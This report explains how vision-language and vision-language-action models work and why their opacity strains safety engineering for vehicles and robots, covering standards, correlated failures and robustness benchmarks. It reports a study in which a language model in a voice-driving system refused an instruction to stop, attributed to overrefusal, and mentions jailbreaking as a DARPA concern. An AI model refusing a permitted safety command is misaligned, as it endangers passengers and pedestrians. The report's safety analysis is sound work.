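# Multimodal Foundation Models as Black Boxes in Safety-Critical Systems

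## What does a multimodal foundation model compute, and in what sense is it a black box?

A multimodal foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained on broad data, that accepts more than one kind of input, such as images and text. A neural network is a long calculation made up of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People don't set the weights by hand. A training procedure gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs resemble those in the training data. The most familiar kind of multimodal foundation model is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and returns text. Since 2023 roboticists have also built vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and an instruction into movements of a robot or a vehicle. They usually do this by training a VLM further.

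Foundation models appeal to engineers because their training data is broad. Driving has a "long tail" of rare situations, and a fleet can collect many lifetimes of driving, at great cost, and still miss many of them, as Ivanovic (2024) pointed out in *Revolutionizing AV Development with Foundation Models*, a talk from NVIDIA's vehicle research group. A network pretrained on the web has at least processed pictures of horses on roads and of police cars with their lights on.

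Suppose a vehicle is approaching a junction with a stop sign, and its passenger has asked it to turn left at the stop sign. A pedestrian is on the crossing that the vehicle would drive over as it turns. A competent driver stops, lets the pedestrian finish crossing and then turns. The vehicle's software must use a model to produce either a plan or a movement of the steering wheel from a camera image and the passenger's short request.

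### From a picture and a sentence to text

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released robot controller built on a standard VLM. Its input image is 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder divides the image into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each, which is a list of numbers summarising what the patch contains. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports 256 patches, which implies a 16-by-16 grid of squares 14 pixels wide. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. Ordinary software splits the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The language model then processes both sets of vectors as one sequence, in which a patch showing a pedestrian and the word "left" are represented in the same format.

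A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then processes the sequence. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors that precede it, and computes the weights from the vectors themselves. After a few dozen layers, the last vector can carry information from the whole image and the whole instruction. No line of code tests whether a pedestrian is present. If the last vector depends on the pedestrian, that is because training happened to produce parameters that carry the information there.

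From the last vector the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation for the next token until the text is complete. Suppose that at the junction "Stop" has a probability of 0.95 as the first word of the plan and "Turn" has 0.04 (the numbers are invented). On about one approach in twenty-five, with the same image and instruction, the plan will open with the turn, and every later token will continue from that opening. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token. The output is then repeatable, at least in principle, but still not predictable, because the only general way to find out what the model returns for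 a new image is to run it.

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, write all of this as a single function:

$$M: \mathcal{I} \times \mathcal{T} \to \mathcal{T} \times [0,1]$$

The multimodal foundation model takes an image from the set $\mathcal{I}$ of possible images and a task description from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible texts, and returns a text and a confidence between 0 and 1. Bhatt and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model (VLM) with published weights. To get the confidence, they used a follow-up question about whether the plan satisfied a list of driving rules, and took the probability of the token "Y". The confidence is therefore a next-token probability computed by the same network that wrote the plan, and they calibrate it against checked examples before relying on it.

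They also prompted the model with example exchanges to set the format of its plans. In one, which is almost the same as the left turn above, they answered "Turn left at the stop sign" with a plan to stop, wait for the pedestrian and turn left. Before any extra training, the model itself did less well with an image of a red light, pedestrians crossing and no stop sign. Instructed to turn right at the stop sign, it returned a plan with two steps, "Pay attention to the stop sign" and "Turn right onto the street". The plan did not mention that the sign was missing or allow for the pedestrians.

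### From text to movement

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) used the same machinery to control a robot arm by writing its movements as text. Each command consisted of a displacement in three directions, a rotation about three axes, the opening of the gripper and a flag for ending the task. They divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 bins, assigned each bin a token, and trained existing VLMs on a mix of robot demonstrations and web data. The model outputs an action as a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which a short program converts into motion. While the robot is operating, the software samples only from the valid action tokens, which guarantees that each command is well formed but does nothing to make it safe.

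OpenVLA works in the same way, with seven quantities per command and therefore $256^7$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, possible commands at every step. Its designers spread the bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the values in the training data, so no single command can be much larger than an ordinary training movement. This limits the size of each step, but not where a series of steps can lead. The model also has no memory. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes its input at each step as one image and one instruction. In a driving model of this design, the input would not include a pedestrian who had just walked behind a parked van.

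Bins are coarse, and producing tokens one at a time is slow. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, the first of a series of models from the company Physical Intelligence, added a separate "action expert" of 300 million weights to a VLM of 3 billion. It produces a chunk of 50 future actions at once, as continuous numbers, by a technique called flow matching. The calculation starts from pure random noise $A^0$ and moves it in ten small steps towards a plausible movement:

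$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

Here $o$ is the current observation (images, instruction, joint angles) and $v_\theta$ is the trained network's estimate of the direction from the present noisy values to actions like those in the demonstrations. The arm can run at up to 50 commands a second. The randomness now comes from the starting noise instead of the choice of tokens, and a different draw can give a different movement for the same scene. This is useful because, if human demonstrators passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a network trained to output one best movement may average the two and steer into the obstacle. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the noise with the actions the robot has just executed.

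The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes all these designs with one expression, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, which is a probability distribution over the next action $a_t$, given the observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), current VLAs still consist mainly of a VLM, usually with 2 to 4 billion weights, with an action module attached.

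The system around it has grown. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a 4-billion-weight VLM, an action expert of 860 million weights, and an encoder for recent video, which supplies the memory that OpenVLA lacks. At run time, a second network writes the next subtask ("open the fridge door"), and a third generates pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The action expert works from both, so part of its input is the output of other opaque models. The training data included failures, with labels for quality and mistakes, and at run time the operators put "high quality" and "no mistake" in the prompt. This makes good behaviour more likely but does not rule out bad behaviour.

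### Perception, planning and control

A multimodal foundation model can be used for perception, planning or direct control in a robot or vehicle. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing systems by these three roles. At a junction, a model used for perception returns "stop sign, pedestrian on the crossing", and conventional software does the driving. A model used for planning returns "stop, wait, turn left", which lower-level controllers carry out. In direct control, the model's output directly specifies the movement.

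How much an outsider can check depends on the model's job. Engineers can compare a list of objects with a labelled image, or use a program to test a written plan against traffic rules, as Bhatt and colleagues do. Steering angles do not show what they were based on. If the vehicle rolls forward at the crossing, the angles do not reveal whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and moved the vehicle anyway.

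Systems doing all three jobs exist in 2026, though some are closer to ordinary use than others. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give two examples from practice in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a peer-reviewed roadmap. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto uses a VLM to recognise driving scenarios, and the Japanese company TIER IV is connecting a language model to its vehicles. Kim and colleagues class Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning, as a planner and Google's Gemini Robotics as a direct controller. The π models are in modest commercial use. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published on its website a business partner's account of robots that package online orders at customers' sites and perform markedly better with π0.6 than with π0. Given its source, the account establishes that the robots are in use but provides little evidence of how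 often they fail.

In any of these settings the model runs in a closed loop, so each output changes the world and, with it, the next input. If the vehicle creeps a metre too far towards the crossing, its next image shows the pedestrian from an angle that few careful drivers recorded, and the model must choose its next action from a position that its training data barely covers. Errors can compound this way over many steps, which Li and colleagues list among the differences between VLAs and chatbots. Speed also matters. The largest RT-2 model produced one to three commands a second, which is tolerable for a robot arm in an office kitchen, but a car at 30 kilometres an hour would travel three to eight metres between commands.

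### Closed boxes and open ones

People call these models black boxes for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

One sense in which a model can be a black box is that outsiders lack access to it. A company hosts the model on its own computers, and outsiders can only choose inputs and observe outputs. This is black-box access in the strict sense. Some hosts return probabilities along with the text, while others return only the text, which prevents outsiders from computing a confidence like that of Bhatt and colleagues. *OpenVLA* gives lack of access as a reason for developing its model, since the leading VLAs before it were closed and little was visible of their architecture, training or data. *Physical Intelligence*, a profile on the investor-research site Sacra, describes that company's hosted service, still in beta, alongside its openly released models π0 and π0.5.

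The other reason is lack of understanding, which would remain even if a contract or court order gave engineers complete access. With the weights on their own machine (white-box access), engineers can read every number in the network, record every intermediate vector and replay any output, but they cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave at a junction it has not yet encountered. For example, the seven billion weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B are public, and Bhatt and colleagues retrained the model themselves, yet they write that "due to the black-box nature" of the model they cannot guarantee that its plans satisfy the rules.

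Models can also be only partly open. The OpenVLA team released the model's weights, code and robot data, but built it on two vision encoders and the language model Llama 2. The developers of those three components released the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can't check, for example, how many pedestrian crossings appeared in the encoders' pretraining data.

### What it would take to characterise the model

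To characterise a component is to state three things about it: a specification $S$ (what it must do), a domain $D$ in which the statement holds, and a bound $\varepsilon$ on how often it fails there. In symbols,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,M(x) \text{ violates } S\,] \le \varepsilon$$

For the left turn, $S$ might be that the vehicle never enters the crossing while a pedestrian is on it, $D$ might be signed urban junctions in dry daylight, and $\varepsilon$ might be one failure in ten million turns, though none of the three is easy to specify.

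Bhatt and colleagues wrote ten driving rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true always, next or eventually. For example, $\Box(\text{pedestrian} \to \text{wait})$ means that the vehicle must always wait if there is a pedestrian. The rules cover lights, stop signs, cars and pedestrians, but leave out cyclists, speed and distance. Another rule requires the vehicle to move forward wherever there is neither a stop sign nor a traffic light, so if there is a pedestrian in such a place, the vehicle must both wait and move forward. An engineer can easily fix this conflict, but it suggests that a list long enough for a real city would probably have more of them.

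The vehicle industry calls the domain the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, tasks) in which a system is meant to work. In 2024, Ivanovic described driverless operation as confined to certain operational design domains. Such a domain is described in words, but the model's input is an array of pixels, and no formula identifies which arrays show a signed junction in dry daylight. The bound also depends on how often each situation occurs within the domain, which the description does not specify.

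As for the bound, the obvious method would be to try every input and count the failures. OpenVLA's small picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values, and each value can take 256 levels. The number of possible pictures is therefore

$$256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

For comparison, physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around $10^{80}$ atoms. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless static, so the number of possible pictures overstates the difficulty. A fairer count might describe the junction by fifty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sun is low, whether the sign is dirty, and whether the pedestrian has a pushchair. That leaves $2^{50}$ scenes, or about $10^{15}$, and a simulator running a million per second would need about 36 years to get through them. Varying the wording of the instruction or letting the scene unfold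 over time would add more cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that open-world use makes exhaustive specification and testing infeasible.

A large number of possible inputs does not by itself prevent engineers from certifying a system by testing. A steel beam can carry infinitely many different loads, yet engineers certify it from a handful of tests because they know from mechanics that a beam that holds ten tonnes in the middle will also hold nine. To certify the model at the junction the same way, they would need reason to believe that if it responds correctly to one image, it will also respond correctly to similar ones, such as an image with the pedestrian half a metre further on or in a darker coat.

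## What does safety engineering lose when a component is opaque?

Engineers certify complicated systems, including the software that flies airliners, without testing every input. They rely on an argument about how the system works, and test results are only part of that argument. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the argument's usual form and explains why machine learning doesn't fit it.

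### An argument made of parts

The argument starts from hazards, meaning circumstances with an unacceptable risk of harm. For the left turn at the stop sign, one hazard is that the vehicle drives onto the crossing while a pedestrian is on it. From the hazard, engineers derive a requirement for the whole vehicle (stop short of an occupied crossing) and give each component a share of it. Suppose the vehicle approaches at 30 kilometres an hour, or 8.3 metres a second. The camera system must report a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds of the vehicle coming within ten metres of the crossing, the planner must order braking within another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes must then stop the vehicle within 6 metres (the numbers are invented). The stopping distance is

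$$8.3 \times 0.3 + 8.3 \times 0.1 + 6 \approx 9.3 \text{ metres}$$

which leaves 0.7 metres to spare. The brake supplier can check the brakes without knowing anything about cameras, and simple arithmetic joins the results.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specifications cover the requirements, that the implementation meets the specifications, and that anything else in the implementation, such as unused functions in a software library, does no harm. They record the claims, evidence and reasoning in a document called a safety case or assurance case. This work also makes testing more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if engineers are 95% confident that a design has no faults, they can expect a system that passes a test without failure to run without failure for about another ten times the length of the test. Without that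 confidence, the same result gives only an even chance of a further failure-free period as long as the test.

### Where a pretrained model breaks the argument

If a VLM takes over the camera system's job, engineers can still write down the VLM's share of the requirement. But its developers did not build it to meet that requirement, and no document specifies what it should return for each image.

Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a specific part of an opaque network. In conventional code, an auditor can point to the lines that implement a requirement and to the tests that exercise them. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) gives the example of a requirement to "always detect pedestrians", which is in words, while the network receives raw pixels. The paper proposes connecting the two with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. In the paper's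 example, a feature counts as present if the score exceeds 0.4. This connects words to pixels, but it relies on a second opaque model and a threshold that the user picks.

Checking that a component's extra functions are harmless is harder still. A software library may contain a few functions that the vehicle never uses, but most of what a pretrained model can do is unrelated to driving, and engineers cannot remove these capabilities or show that they will stay dormant. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, reports an example. The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech and uses a language model to turn it into vehicle commands, with four different language models and thirty spoken commands. One model refused an instruction to stop. Feakins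 and colleagues attribute this to overrefusal, a known side effect of training general-purpose models to decline harmful requests. Their experiment shows that such failures exist, but they make no claim about how often these failures would occur on the road.

The refusal also shows why engineers have no catalogue of failure modes for these models. A brake valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and engineers can design for each case. For software, analysts work through guide words, asking what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. "Absent" would have led them to consider a missing stop command, but probably not that a working model might cause it by refusing the request. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding guide words such as "is a lie" for AI, but nobody can show that the longer list is complete.

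After an accident, engineers also need to find the fault. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the radar software classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar (laser ranging) software then switched between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the labels kept changing, the tracking software never established a path for her. Investigators could use the labels to trace the failure to the way the software combined its sensors. If a single VLA had been driving, the log would have contained images and steering commands but no labels. The cause could have been in the encoder's pretraining, the driving data, the fine-tuning or the prompt, and a different company might have been responsible for each.

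Investigators could still examine an opaque system's decisions after the event. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports a talk by Ruzica Piskac of Yale on a method that alters the recorded circumstances to determine whether the vehicle would have decided differently. That can help a court establish whether a decision was reasonable or reckless, but an engineer would still have to find out what to repair.

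### Two channels with one weakness

When one component isn't reliable enough, engineers often add a second. ISO 26262, the vehicle industry's main standard for electronic malfunctions, grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and a higher level requires more rigorous work. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes how engineers can split a requirement with a high ASIL between redundant subsystems with lower ones, provided the subsystems are independent and diverse.

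Suppose two channels watch for pedestrians, the vehicle stops if either reports one, and each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000, or 1,000,000, demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both. With $p$ for the failure rate of one channel and $\beta$ for the shared fraction,

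$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The second channel now makes the system ten times safer instead of a thousand times. Reducing the channels' separate weaknesses would barely help, because the failures they share account for almost all of the total failure probability.

Two programs that use the same pretrained encoder could plausibly fail for the same reason. If the encoder computes nearly the same vectors for a pedestrian in a dark coat and the shadow behind her, both programs will have difficulty distinguishing the pedestrian from the shadow, even if separate teams wrote them.

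Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured this effect on medical images, in which the models had to outline structures such as polyps. They kept each pretrained encoder fixed and trained small output layers on top of it. Output layers on the same encoder did well and badly on almost the same images, with average correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Different encoders shared fewer failures, but still many. Choi and colleagues express the result as an effective number of independent models,

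$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

where $M$ is the actual number and $\rho$ the average correlation between their failures. Four different encoders were worth between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task, which implies a $\rho$ of roughly 0.12 to 0.52. If correlations of that size held for the two pedestrian channels, they would fail together between once in 8,000 and once in 1,900 demands. This is a rough extrapolation, since Choi and colleagues counted any score in the lowest third as a failure, and rare failures on the road may overlap more or less than that. It does suggest that a shared tenth is not a pessimistic assumption.

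Poor conditions may make the overlap worse. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared 14 multimodal models on clean and corrupted inputs. On clean inputs, both models in an average pair failed 17% of the examples that at least one of them failed. Under the strongest corruption, that share was 49%. Chance explains part of the rise, because models that fail more often also share more failures by chance. Two models that each failed a random half of the examples would overlap by 33%. The practical effect on the vehicle is the same, since the backup is most likely to be wrong in conditions where the first channel is also more likely to fail.

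Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can justify modest confidence that failures are independent but have no feasible way to confirm it. They would rather rely on a conventionally engineered backup. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) follows the same reasoning to fit an AI component into ISO 26262. It makes a separate, verifiable monitor responsible for detecting the component's failures and triggering a safe state.

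### When the model changes

If the manufacturer fits new brakes, engineers can recheck the six-metre figure and keep most of the other evidence. Fine-tuning a network, however, can alter behaviour unrelated to the new examples, so engineers cannot tell in advance which earlier results still hold. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 research finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning a language model on seemingly harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, could have unintended consequences.

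A hosted model adds a further problem, because the host can replace it without telling the vehicle's manufacturer. The Talk2Drive experiment gives some idea of how this could affect response times. Feakins and colleagues ran the system with its default model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with three newer models under the same conditions. Response times across the four ranged from under 0.1 seconds to many seconds, which is too long for steering. If a host switched models without notice, the manufacturer's test reports would no longer describe the system in use.

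Even a model update that improves performance can invalidate evidence from earlier tests. The packing robots did better overall with π0.6, but they could still have become worse in some rare situations. A manufacturer that has a copy of the weights can keep using the version it tested, which is an advantage of openly released models.

### What the standards ask for

Four documents cover most of this subject for road vehicles, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three of them. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers analyse the hazards, derive safety goals with integrity levels, and design and verify with the rigour those levels require. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from an engineering consultancy, notes that the standard was written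 with items such as braking and steering in mind. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) points to the resulting difficulty that the standard assigns requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can enumerate. A VLM may miss a pedestrian even though every chip worked perfectly. The 2018 edition of the standard is still current. ISO closed the comment period on a new working draft of the first part in March 2026. Another consultancy, Omnex (2026), expects publication in the second quarter of 2028, though ISO has not confirmed that date.

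ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These hazards can come from inadequate specification or inadequate performance, so the standard covers a model's failure to detect a pedestrian. It suits learned components better than ISO 26262 does, but engineers still have to define the intended function and find the situations in which the model performs inadequately. The first edition remains in force, and ISO registered a revision in October 2025.

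ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It covers training data, safety analysis, monitoring in use, and re-approval after retraining. Its introduction says that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, given the range of applications and the pace of change, and it tells each project to build its own assurance argument. The document covers the vehicle's interactions with AI elements outside it but not the development of those elements, so a manufacturer using a hosted VLM would have to look elsewhere for rules on how the host builds it. Feakins and colleagues add that the document has only a few short passages on value alignment, the property at issue when a model refuses to stop. ISO marked this first edition for revision in February 2026.

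The fourth document is UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023), which covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It centres on a safety case, and UL lists machine learning among the subjects it addresses. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a supporting claim is failing, such as how often vehicles come within a metre of a pedestrian. Of the four, UL 4600 probably accommodates an opaque model most easily, but the safety case still depends on the quality of its evidence.

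When Feakins and colleagues drew up a safety argument for steering by language model, parts of it had no supporting evidence because most of the models were too slow and it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) provides templates for arguments about end-to-end driving, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) provides them for VLAs. These templates can help engineers organise an argument, but the engineers still have to find the evidence.

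The American defence research agency DARPA says it is funding a programme called SAFRON (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments) because current assurance methods are inadequate for robots that take instructions in ordinary language and act in open environments. It contrasts these robots with earlier autonomous systems, which were designed for narrow and precise conditions. DARPA wants to rule out hallucination, false confidence and "jailbreaking" (manipulating a model into misbehaving). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2024) reports that the programme's central question is how, and how far, anyone can assure that such robots behave only as people direct and intend.

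### The comparison with human drivers

A sceptic might object that safety engineers are asking for something society has never required of people. A learner driver gets a licence after an examiner watches them drive for a short while, without inspecting their brain. If good behaviour is enough evidence for a person, it should be enough for a network, especially as a network can sit a far longer test.

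The examiner, however, can draw on people's long experience of human drivers. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a grey coat will almost certainly stop for one in a red coat. This background knowledge lets a short test support predictions about a much longer period, as confidence in a design does for Bloomfield and Rushby. Nobody has comparable experience of how pretrained models behave after passing a test.

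A careless driver endangers the people around one car, but a fleet of 100,000 vehicles running the same weights shares the same weaknesses, and one update may change them all. The public may also expect more of machines than of human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who compared Germany's roughly 3,200 traffic deaths a year with a hypothetical 320 from driverless cars and said the smaller number would be a disaster.

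The objection is stronger where failures do little harm. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that direct testing might establish a failure rate of about one in 1,000 if the tests reproduce real operating conditions. That could be enough for a robot that packs online orders, where a failure may only mean a dropped order. A car driving near pedestrians needs a far lower failure rate. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the public safety evidence for end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark results.

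Engineers can begin to build something like the examiner's background knowledge by slightly changing an image or instruction and recording what the model does.

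## How much do the outputs change when the inputs change?

Engineers need to know how much the output varies when the input stays the same before they can measure the effect of changing the input.

### The same input twice

A hosted model often gives different outputs for identical inputs, even when operators turn off random token sampling or reuse the same starting noise.

The reason is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives a simple case:

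$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is so small compared with $10^{20}$. Servers usually process requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the server adds numbers. The scores for the next token then differ in their last digits. This can change which token scores highest only if the top scores are nearly equal. When the top token changes, the rest of the text continues from the new one.

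In 2025, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that nearly all hosted language models give inconsistent results mainly because the load on a server varies, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison's blog, 2025). According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work, the lab switched off random sampling and sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model. It got 80 different completions. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

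The repair slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about a widely used server program, reports an average slowdown of 34% for LMSYS's version and cites 61.5% for the lab's. The delay could matter to a planner that has a tenth of a second to order braking. A vehicle that runs the model on its own computer, one request at a time, probably won't have varying batches.

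### Twenty-two changes to a tabletop task

Engineers can test how a model responds to changed inputs by altering something that should leave the task the same, such as the sharpness of the image or the wording of the instruction, and checking whether the robot still succeeds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERO-MOR* with seven VLAs, including π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs movements as continuous values, several steps at a time. They used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack.

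Their 22 perturbations enter at different points between camera and motor. Ten affect the image (blur, noise, shadow, a splash of coffee on the lens) and four affect the instruction. Three corrupt the robot's readings of its own position, which roboticists call proprioception. Three more disturb the commands on their way to the motors, and two alter the scene itself. Each perturbation comes in three strengths. Occlusion, for instance, hides 10, 20 or 40% of the image, and an action delay holds commands back by one, three or five steps. With 40 tasks and five random seeds for each, the number of perturbed runs per model is

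$$40 \times 22 \times 3 \times 5 = 13{,}200$$

Another 200 unperturbed or "clean" runs per model bring the total to 93,800 for the seven models. Every perturbed run has a clean counterpart with the same task and seed, and the same program judges both. All seven models did much worse on the perturbed runs:

| Model | Clean success (%) | Perturbed success (%) | Relative robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
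| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 |

Relative robustness is perturbed success divided by clean success. For π0.5,

$$RR = \frac{62.68}{97.00} = 0.646$$

so the model kept about 65% of its clean success rate. The ratio allows for where each model started. UniVLA lost 39 percentage points, fewer than OpenVLA-OFT's 44, but it had less to lose and kept a smaller share. Relative robustness is not quite the chance that a successful run would survive a perturbation, because some runs fail when clean and succeed when perturbed, and these count too.

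The size of the average drop is probably less reliable evidence than the contrasts between models and between perturbations. Compressing the camera images as JPEGs at quality 90, which a person would hardly notice, cut π0.5's success from 97% to 74.5%. For five of the models (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, GR00T-N1.7 and TBD-VLA), even the mildest version of every perturbation lowered success by at least 17 percentage points. Stronger versions often did little further damage, and some did less. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of runs with one irrelevant object on the table, but in 93% with five. Chen and colleagues do not explain why mild perturbations lower success so much. Part of the loss may come from the test set-up. For example, each run is limited to 220 steps, so a slow success counts as a failure.

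### Why one number is not enough

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% on clean inputs, but their scores differed by nearly eight percentage points under perturbation. π0.5 and TBD-VLA have similar relative robustness but opposite weaknesses. The next table gives success rates from Chen and colleagues at each perturbation strength.

| Perturbation | Model | Mild (%) | Medium (%) | Strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
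| Motion blur | π0.5 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| Missing proprioception | π0.5 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Missing proprioception | TBD-VLA | 68.0 | 39.5 | 0.5 |
| Distracting instruction | π0.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| Distracting instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Action delay | π0.5 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |

Each success rate comes from 200 runs, so a rate near 70% could be off by about six points either way by chance. The collapses are far larger. With strong motion blur, π0.5 succeeded once in 200 runs, while TBD-VLA performed about as well as with mild blur. When the robot's readings of its own position (proprioception) were removed entirely, TBD-VLA collapsed and π0.5 held up. A customer choosing between the two would need to know whether blurred images or lost position readings were more likely in their factory.

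Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2% of its success rate on clean inputs and TBD-VLA kept 69%, averaged over the three blur strengths. The mean over all seven models was 46%, which is a poor estimate for either one.

Performance falls gradually under some input changes and abruptly under others. Delaying the commands harmed the performance of all seven models, and longer delays harmed it more. Adding a single irrelevant clause to the instruction made OpenVLA-OFT fail almost completely, although with typing errors or paraphrases it kept about two thirds of its success rate on unaltered inputs. AVA-VLA failed in the same way, but the other five models did not. Chen and colleagues suggest looking at how OpenVLA-OFT formats its instructions, how it weights their words and what its training data covered, but they did not establish which of these was responsible.

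The shape matters because testing a few points is useful only if engineers can infer the rest, as they can for a steel beam. An engineer who tested π0.5 and TBD-VLA with mild blur would have found that they performed equally well, and would have had no sign that one of them would fail almost completely under stronger blur. The overall score also arbitrarily gives all 22 perturbations equal weight, so delay counts for 1/22 of it. Delay might deserve much more weight for a vehicle that depends on a slow language model, such as some of those in the Talk2Drive experiment.

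### Successful runs can change too

A success rate counts all successes equally. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, examined how robots behaved in successful runs. They ran π0.5 and another VLA, VLANeXt, on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT on one. They perturbed the tasks using LIBERO-Plus, an extension of LIBERO that alters, among other things, the camera position, the lighting and the robot's starting pose. They measured duration, path length, total movement of the gripper, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk means abrupt movement and more wear on the arm.

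After the camera was moved in one group of tasks, π0.5 and VLANeXt had nearly the same success rate, 69.7% and 68.0%, but their successful runs changed by very different amounts. In the typical task, π0.5 took 22.5% longer than with the camera in its usual place, with 24% more jerk and 38% more gripper movement. The increases for VLANeXt were 4%, 3% and 2.5%. Higham and colleagues show one run in which π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and still met the goal. This is harmless with a bowl but would not be with a cup of hot coffee. Nor would it be harmless for a vehicle to brake late and hard, even if it stopped in time.

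Across 63 combinations of model, task group and perturbation, the conditions that lowered success rates most also tended to change successful runs most. The relationship was moderate, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.56 for duration, jerk and gripper movement, so engineers who recorded only success would miss cases like the one above.

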